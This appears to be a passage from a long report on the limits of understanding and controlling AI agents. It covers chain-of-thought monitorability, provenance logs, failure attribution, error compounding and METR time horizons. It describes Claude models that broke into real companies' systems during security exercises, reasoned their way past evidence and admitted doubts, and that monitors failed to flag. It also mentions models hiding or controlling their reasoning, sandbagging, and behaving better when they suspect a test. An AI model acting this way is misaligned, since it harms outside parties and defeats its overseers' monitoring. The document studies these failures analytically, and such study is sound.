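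The reasons for an action are also becoming harder to see. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance, because models that can't shape their reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. That reassurance was much weaker six months later, when Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time. In reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about a sunlit desk in its reasoning and still answered correctly.

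Astra also wrote shorter reasoning, and more often wrote almost none. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task Astra can do without any written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning, because fewer problems are hard enough to require it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) weakens it further with cases where monitoring failed even though the model needed its written reasoning. Those cases involved harmless behavior and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to dangerous behavior in larger models.

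OpenAI's most worrying results came from tests in which it told Astra to evade its monitors, and it found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. Astra also respected limits better than its predecessor. But it seems clear that models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to work without written reasoning to how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, a skill developers are always trying to improve. The company expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of models before their release.

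Developers may be able to slow the decline in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models specifically for monitorability improved it, whether or not it had already degraded. A model's written reasoning is worth reading for now, but an organization that switches to a newer model can't assume its monitor will work as well as before.

### Context, other agents and outside tools

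Unlike written reasoning, the context comes from the harness, which could in principle save every word of it. But even a perfect copy doesn't show which words influenced the action.

In one example from Karvonen and colleagues, a model invented a file name for a tool call when the real name was missing. The cause was a line in its standing instructions that told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that line, the model reported that the file was missing. In another example, a model helped an employee get around safety review and legal oversight because its instructions told it to be direct, honest and bold. A manager reading either set of instructions would probably not have picked out the line responsible.

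The researchers found these causes by changing the prompt and running the model again. In another case, Gemma, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 runs. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs. This kind of test costs one or two dollars and doesn't require access to activations, so it is probably the most practical way for an operator to investigate why an agent did something.

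This method has limits. The researchers excluded behavior that shifted with tiny changes of wording for no apparent reason, and some of an agent's choices may be like that. The shop would have to simulate the payment service, or each run could send the customer another 41 dollars. It would also need the exact context from the moment of the refund. If the harness kept only a compacted version, nobody can restore the note about gift orders that the agent saw at ticket 12 and test whether losing it changed the agent's decision.

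Handing work to another agent causes a similar loss. The refund agent might pass all damage claims to a second agent with a one-line summary of the policy. The second agent never sees the original policy, and the first sees only the second's report. A wrong refund might be a reasonable result of a bad summary, and a manager with only one agent's record could miss this. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned that safety constraints on an agent must also apply to the agents it creates, and that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another.

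When an agent uses an outside tool, the harness can record the request and the reply, but not the provider's code, data or automatic rules behind the reply. The agents in *World of Workflows* received success messages while hidden workflows changed other records, and their operators would have found the same messages in the log. If the shop's order server returned an out-of-date price, the agent's refund would be wrong and the agent's record would not show why.

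The provider has the opposite problem because, as Chan and colleagues note, it sees only the part of the run that concerns its own service. To reconstruct ticket 212, the shop might need records from the order server, the payment company and the model's developer. The parties that keep these records have little reason to make their formats compatible.

### Logs and provenance records

An ordinary log lists events in sequence: the agent read the policy, looked up the order and issued a refund. It shows that the agent issued the refund after reading the policy, but not whether the refund depended on the policy.

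Provenance records add the missing links. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, describes such a record as a graph. Some points in the graph are pieces of information, such as instructions, documents, tool results and messages. Others are steps, such as tool calls and handovers to other agents. The links show how these relate, for example that a step used a document or that a tool result supports a claim.

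For a correct refund on ticket 212, the amount of 1800 cents would link to the price in the order record, and the order record would link to the lookup that returned it. The decision to refund would link to the customer's claim, the clause on breakages and the manager's instruction. If the amount had no link to any price, a reviewer would know to check the amount first.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Similarly, the decision on ticket 211 might influence the refund on ticket 212, but it is not a valid reason under the returns policy. A manager has to know what influenced the refund in order to repair the agent, and what supports it in order to decide whether it should stand.

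The harness can reliably record that a call ran, its arguments and what it returned, but it can't observe which sentence of the policy the model relied on. Another program has to infer that link or the model has to state it, so the provenance record has the same weakness as written reasoning. In one of Anthropic's case studies with natural language autoencoders, a model called a rigged calculator that returned a wrong answer. The model ignored the result without saying so and gave the answer it had worked out itself. A log would have shown the calculator call followed by the answer, and most readers would have assumed that the answer came from the calculator.

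The field is also young. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests a complete provenance chain, and few systems reported to protect their records against tampering. They chose the works by following citations, without an independent second reviewer, so they may have missed some. Even so, a shop that buys a product with "full traceability" should ask which links the software observed and which it inferred.

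### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even with a good log of a failed run, someone has to find the step that caused the failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. The Who&When benchmark made this task measurable in 2025. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs by groups of agents that were browsing the web, writing code and answering research questions. Each run is labeled with its first decisive error.

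*DeFA* (2026) reran one of the benchmark's original methods, in which a model goes through the record step by step. The method found the exact step in 22 to 27% of runs, a step within three places of it in about 60%, and the responsible agent in 41 to 47%. Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because the same agent may act many times in one run. Other methods may do better, but these results suggest that a model simply given a log will often find the right part of it but usually name the wrong step.

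People also have trouble finding where a run went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing long runs by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. The labels are often ambiguous, and it can take an expert to decide which step was decisive. In ticket 212, for example, the decisive error could be the call without an amount, or the agent's earlier reading of "my money back". One could also blame the manager, whose policy didn't mention postage, or the payment service, which refunds everything by default.

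A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids part of this problem by creating the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, inserted an error in each and kept only those that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. These runs are a much better basis for measurement, although inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make themselves. *DeFA* notes that some runs still have more than one acceptable answer.

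Sometimes the agent isn't at fault for a failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* examined 100 failed runs of tasks that used MCP tools, and removed 12 because the agent's behavior hadn't caused the failure. An investigator looking only for the agent's mistake would still have found one in some of those cases.

### The agent's own explanation

The manager can ask the agent why it refunded 41 dollars, and it will usually give a clear and apologetic answer. But the model generates this answer like any other text, from its context, which now includes the record of the refund and the manager's question, rather than by looking up a stored reason. The wording of the question can also influence the answer. An agent asked why it ignored the policy will tend to explain how it ignored the policy, even if it never had the relevant clause.

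Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model knows something about itself that an outsider doesn't. They trained one model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behavior, and trained a second model on the same data to predict the first model's behavior. The first model predicted no better than the second, though it should have if it had some private access to its own workings. Both models were small and earlier studies disagree, so the question isn't settled. On this evidence, though, asking an agent why it acted is roughly as informative as showing the transcript to another model.

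Models have been trained to explain themselves in ordinary prose. Their explanations helped weaker models predict behavior but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Šekrst and Geld compare this with findings in psychology that people's explanations of their own behavior can differ from what caused it. Because an agent's account can be wrong in the same way, it is best treated as a list of claims to check. The PocketOS agent's "confession" was useful mainly because other evidence agreed with it. If the refund agent writes that it followed the clause on breakages, the manager can check whether that clause was in the context, then remove it and run the ticket again to see whether the decision changes.

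### When incomplete insight is enough

Laurynas Adomaitis, who studies agents at the Swedish research institute RISE, argues that control means "having signals good enough to act on" rather than access to every detail. An experienced project manager doesn't know everything about a project, but can often sense when it is going wrong and step in. This opinion is drawn from practice rather than experiment, and a project manager's instincts come from years of working with people. But his view fits much of the evidence on agents. OpenAI's tests indicate that, for many severe kinds of misbehavior, a monitor could recognise highly destructive actions without reading any of the agent's reasoning.

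Such signals are enough when they arrive in time and the right response doesn't depend on the reason. The shop should hold a refund that exceeds the price of the broken goods, whether the agent misread the ticket, lost part of the policy or followed an instruction that a customer had slipped into a complaint. Likewise, anyone who had seen that the PocketOS agent was about to delete a volume without being asked could have stopped it without knowing why it was doing so.

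They are not enough when a harmful action looks the same as a harmless one. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately underperforms in safety research and produces results that look just like an honest failure. In the shop, an agent might turn down borderline claims more often when the customer writes poor English. Each refusal could be defensible under the policy, so the manager would have to compare many tickets, or rerun some with the English corrected, to discover the pattern.

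Limits on an agent's actions are not enough when someone is owed a reason for what the agent did. A rule that blocks large refunds protects a shop's money, but it doesn't explain why the agent rejected a customer's claim. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not gain capability at the expense of scrutability.

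## What an investigation of four agent failures could establish

A shop that wants to know why its agent sent a customer 41 dollars can read whatever reasoning the provider releases and rerun the ticket a few times. The model's developer has the complete reasoning, the activations and the training records, and can rerun any moment of a failed run as often as it likes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) applies all of this to four cases in which the company's own models broke into the systems of outside organisations. An investigator with this access should be better placed than anyone else to explain an agent's chain of decisions.

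### The four incidents

All four failures happened in security exercises, where the model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't list which systems belonged to the exercise. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and didn't have the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

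Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. Fifteen outside machines, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software, installed it, and the model then entered one company's live database. An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its practice target when the environment shut the target down on schedule. The model looked elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and in one of those runs it deleted a user's account.

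In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept it running. It tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic missed this case in its first search and has studied it less closely than the others. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

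### The four methods

The investigators began by reading the model's written reasoning alongside its actions. The hint tests show that this reasoning can omit what determined an action.

They also stopped the transcript at chosen points, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted the run, and recorded the model's answer. But the wording of the question affects the answer. The model often replied differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?"

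The investigators studied the model's internal state with natural language autoencoders, whose output can include invented details, and a tool called the template lens. The lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in ordinary text. It gives only a score for a single word, so it might detect something like "perhaps" without showing what the uncertainty was about.

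Finally, the investigators edited the transcript and ran the model again from that point to see whether its actions changed. This method is the closest of those used to a proper experiment, and it doesn't depend on the model being honest. But the re-run starts partway through, when the model may already have been acting harmfully for hours, and in the longer re-runs another model has to simulate the tools' replies.

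Other models graded most of the results, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Among the types of evidence, it most trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That preference is slightly odd, since Anthropic's own July account went wrong by relying on what the models wrote. The re-runs are stronger evidence of what affected the models' actions.

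### How Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence

Mythos 5 saw a lot of evidence that it was on the real internet. When the investigators showed each tool output from the run to a separate copy of the model, without any preceding context, these copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly made that judgment about only three outputs, or about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

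The gap is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The investigators asked the separate copies whether each output was real, but nobody asked the model this during the run. The model had also been told that there was no internet access, and the copies hadn't. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a model that has been told it is in one should need more evidence before it concludes that a system is real.

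It shouldn't need an unlimited amount, though. Suppose Mythos 5 began with odds of 1 to 99 that the internet was real. Bayes' rule gives the odds after each new observation:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if real / chance of it if simulated)

Five independent observations, each three times as likely on the real internet, would raise the odds to 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%. These figures are illustrative, and the outputs in the run weren't independent. But the run produced hundreds of them, and the model's stated confidence that it was on the real internet fell instead of rising.

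Shortly after Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in about 88% of its answers to the inserted questions. This rate fell to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900. It was close to zero after the first compaction and remained so when the model published the package. The rate rose again to about 40% after the second compaction, so the effect of compaction isn't as simple as a summary keeping the model's conclusion and dropping its doubts.

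Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary answers and 27% of the time when told that the answer was a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%, although the question gave it no new evidence.

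### Evidence, plain statements and reminders

The re-runs tested whether any of this affected what the model did. The investigators added signs that the system was real when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of re-runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. Adding the signs earlier, before it had done any harm, didn't clearly change its actions either.

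A plain statement worked much better. When the output contained a line stating that the machine was on the live public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never went on to publish the package by its original route. In 22% of these re-runs, it instead looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model seems to have distinguished real targets from simulated ones, but to have treated any uncertainty about whether a target was real as permission to continue.

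The investigators also tried reminding Mythos 5 of its limits by inserting a message, at points close to where it had done harm, stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without a reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing in the context, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the message, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined closely, and suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues on a course because it is already on it.

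Nobody tested gaps longer than three turns, which is very short compared with a run of almost 1,900 actions. The biggest fall came after the first turn, so the effect may level off rather than disappear. The refund agent received the returns policy before the first of 400 tickets, and it may make three tool calls on a single ticket. The effect may be weaker for refunds than for security exercises, but a manager can't assume that a rule at the start of the context will influence the agent as strongly hours later.

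### The research model and a way to stop

The research model thought much more about whether the internet was real. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing this and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. Its reading of the evidence was also skewed, though less than Mythos 5's. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be real, while the model itself called 31% real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous. When the investigators replayed the period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

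The research model later recognised a real company and stopped. When the investigators reran that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and always did so when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real. So the real name mattered, but the good outcome in the original run may have been mostly luck.

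How worrying the 5.5% figure is depends on what the model would have done next. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, the probability that it had stopped after *n* such stretches would be 1 − 0.945ⁿ, which reaches one half at about 12 stretches, or 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked instead, a run that continued once might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

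A different change had a much larger effect. The investigators added an instruction that the model could use a command to end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible and the model gave a valid reason. The research model then ended the task in every re-run within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. When it had already begun to debate whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns 40% of the time.

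The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to stop and couldn't, so a working way to end the task would probably have prevented two of the four incidents, with very little downside. It might have done less for Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7, which still had an apparent route to the answer. The option to end the task also has to be available early, before the model has found something else to try. When the investigators gave the research model unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, but no way to end the task, it left those targets alone but always began to search for others that might be simulated.

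In the shop, the equivalent is a tool for passing a ticket to a person, where using the tool counts as finishing the job. Without one, an agent that can't find the order has to give a refund, refuse, or look for some other way to clear the ticket.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 didn't make the same mistake as the others. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company it was attacking was real, and 75% of the time that it had authorization. It usually said the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers, since the model could reach the site from the exercise network. It hardly ever checked this, and it raised the question of ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of re-runs.

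Opus 4.7 knew which system it had reached but was wrong about what the operator had authorised, so further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. Only information about authorisation changed what the model did. It acted against the site in about 69% of unmodified re-runs and 67% of those with an added record of the company's history. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading data rather than changing it. A message from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

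The models' own accounts were less useful than these re-runs. When the investigators asked who exactly had granted the permission, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that nobody had. When they suggested to the research model that it had explained away evidence, it conceded at least some bias every time. These admissions are weak evidence because the questions were leading.

### What Anthropic withdrew

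Anthropic had first described three of the incidents at the end of July, a week after it began to search for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the models' actions largely to a false belief that they were in a simulation, and called this belief arguably reasonable. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (Alignment is the degree to which a model acts as its developers intend, including within the limits they set.)

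In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A model's repeated statement that it is in a simulation doesn't by itself establish what the model believed, and an investigator still has to explain why the model made it. The correction doesn't imply that the models secretly knew the truth, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

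The July report had also presented the behaviour of the research model, the newest of the three, as somewhat reassuring, because it was the only one that stopped when it recognised a real target. The report warned that three isolated cases prove little, and the 5.5% result shows that this warning was right.

Written reasoning misled software as well as people. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, apparently because the reasoning led it to treat nothing as real. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. But on the research model's run, the same monitor relied on the model having noticed and described the harm, so simply hiding the reasoning from monitors wouldn't solve the problem.

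### Mistake, bias or indifference

The false information given to the models can't explain why Mythos 5 acted just as often after it had admitted that the target might be real, although the simplest reading of the incidents is that this information caused the models' mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes roughly that view and identifies the supply chain for evaluations as the main problem, since one outside partner had built all four exercises. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

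At the other extreme, Mythos 5 may not have cared whether the internet was real or simulated. It noted five times that its next step would work either way, and it never tested the question systematically. But it made none of these notes while considering a harmful action, and a wholly indifferent model would not have abandoned its route after one clear line of text.

Anthropic interprets the behavior as a combination of biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. This explanation fits Mythos 5 best, because that model both skewed its interpretation of the evidence and failed to act on doubts it had admitted. The research model showed a similar bias but more concern about real targets. Opus 4.7 mainly failed to check whether it had permission.

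The interpretability results suggest the same thing, but Anthropic calls them weak. The template lens found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text. The autoencoder produced a "this is real" signal for 44 of the 234 actions whose reasoning referred to a simulation. It also described 103 of 2,430 answers as rationalisations, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But Mythos 5 was writing an argument for continuing, so the phrase may only describe the text. It isn't clear what could settle whether Mythos 5 was deceiving itself, but these tools can't.

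### Checks from outside

A similar incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed a partial check. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a software project run by someone unconnected to the exercise. This time the testers had deliberately provided internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI found one such run among 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

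Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this incident for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the compaction summary, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the target was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

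This agrees well with Anthropic's results. Evidence changed what the model said, while an explicit instruction usually changed what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the clearly invalid arguments in its answers all supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Ordinary confusion should produce some errors in the other direction. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. The two investigations were not entirely separate, since the researchers shared transcripts and discussed their findings with Anthropic.

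Anthropic has also commissioned METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks initially and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its other recent work on the company deals with different questions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concerns the speed of research, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report from August.

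### The search for a cause in training

The evidence in front of the model can explain one action without explaining why the model responded to evidence that way. Anthropic searched its training records and couldn't identify a single root cause. It found milder forms of biased reasoning during training, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding them.

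The investigation did find one likely contributing factor. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

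A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. So training can reduce biased reasoning, though the experiment doesn't show what caused it.

### How far the results apply to ordinary work

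Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack and the released products have further safeguards. That is reasonable for the attacks themselves, since a refund agent, for example, has no reason to break into another company.

Anthropic also tested its models for the underlying habits, using simulated software engineering, data engineering and operations tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates are a poor guide to routine work, because every task was impossible within its limits. But businesses sometimes give agents impossible tasks without realising it. AISI (2026) points out that the findings matter beyond evaluations because people increasingly leave models to carry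 out long tasks unsupervised.

How much newer models have improved is unclear because the measured rates of harmful behavior depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Using 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic counted a wider range of harmful actions, and its automated tester actively tried to provoke them.

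The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so some of the improvement may have come from models behaving better because they suspected a test. Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is also hard to interpret. The same doubt applies to Mythos 5.2, released in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that it was less inclined to escape its test environment in controlled tests.

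## Why control over a long chain cannot be certain

Anthropic's investigators could rerun any moment of a failed run, but they couldn't tell whether a model that carried on for ten actions would have stopped within the next hundred. Better tools for reading models might answer that question, but an operator who wants to be certain about a long chain of actions would still face other problems.

### How small error rates add up

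Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and an error on one step makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it makes at least one error in *n* steps is then

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The refund agent makes two or three tool calls per ticket, so 400 tickets take about 1,000 steps. If it gets 0.1% of steps wrong, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error. If the shop catches and repairs 90% of the errors, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 9.5%.

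Checking therefore helps a lot, but only if there is time to check and the error can be repaired. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and the company recovered its data only because Railway kept other backups.

How much a 63% chance of at least one mistake matters depends on how the steps are connected. The 400 tickets are mostly separate, so the shop should expect about one wrong step, and it can probably afford one wrong refund. But when an agent moves the shop's order database to a new provider, a mistake at step 30 may ruin every step after it.

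Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to work out how long a chain an agent can complete. If it gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, the longest chain it can finish with success rate *s* is roughly

length = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Steps the agent gets right | Chain it finishes 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
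|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Sinha and colleagues draw the optimistic conclusion that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the chain an agent can complete. By this formula, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times as long. The formula is less encouraging for an operator who wants control, because requiring the whole chain to succeed 99% of the time instead of 50% makes it about 69 times shorter.

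### Errors that come in groups

Real agents don't make errors independently. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a deliberately easy task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best kept the total correct through 15 turns less than half the time. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than the models' error rate at the start.

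The models may have done worse in later turns because the context had grown longer, or because they were reacting to their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors this history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models coped almost perfectly with a long history if it was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. The researchers' explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

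Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added up 432. The task is artificial and these models are more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to how a refund agent would perform in late 2026. The scoring also gave no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake, which real agents often do.

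Reasoning doesn't stop a model from continuing in a bad direction. In Anthropic's re-runs of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the model's limits lost much of its effect after just one more turn by the model. A refund agent that interprets "my money back" in ticket 12 as meaning the whole order may do the same for every similar ticket.

Errors also cluster by task. METR, the evaluation organisation, runs each test task six times. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have failed all six runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. Retrying is therefore much less useful than the formula implies, because an agent that has failed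 a task once may be unable to do it at all.

Suppose the refund agent makes no mistakes in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth it misunderstands the refund tool and gets 1% of its steps wrong. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but the chance that a run of 1,000 steps contains an error is about 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if errors were independent. The bad run contains about ten errors, probably all of the same kind. In this example, assuming independence makes failed runs look more common and less serious than they are.

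Grouped errors also make checking less reliable. If a second copy of the same model reviews the refunds, it may share the first copy's misunderstanding. It could catch 90% of errors on average and still approve all ten wrong refunds in the bad run.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the length of tasks that agents can complete. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore indicates how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

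Horizons have grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, though METR's headline figures are usually for 50%.

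The most recent figure for 80% reliability is an estimate of 26.7 hours for the strongest models at the start of September. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached it by extending METR's results with a general index of model capability.

METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the formula from Sinha and colleagues, if errors were independent, an agent that finishes a 40-hour task half the time would finish a 13-hour task 80% of the time and a 35-minute task 99% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since Naam's estimate suggests that the horizon shrinks less between 50% and 80% reliability, and METR fits a different curve. Still, a shop can't assume that an agent with a 50% horizon of a week will do an hour's work reliably.

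Even the 50% figures are uncertain. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. One reason is a shortage of long tasks, since only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite (2026) took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The rapid growth is well established. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples don't mean equal progress, because it is much easier for a model to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours.

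The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR designed the original suite around clear instructions and automatic scoring, and found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that for the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. Naam compared METR-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's reports on their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for comparable models. Naam discusses several objections, including that the capability index may not be ideal and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. These objections could account for part of the gap, but it is large enough that a business shouldn't plan around the benchmark figure.

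*World of Workflows* showed that an agent can finish a task and still break rules. An operator who needs an agent to finish its task and stay within limits should expect a shorter time horizon than the one METR reports.

### What a clean test can show

The shop could skip these calculations and test its own agent. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 representative tickets without a wrong refund. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. Statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound because, at any higher failure rate, at least 95% of such tests would include a failure.

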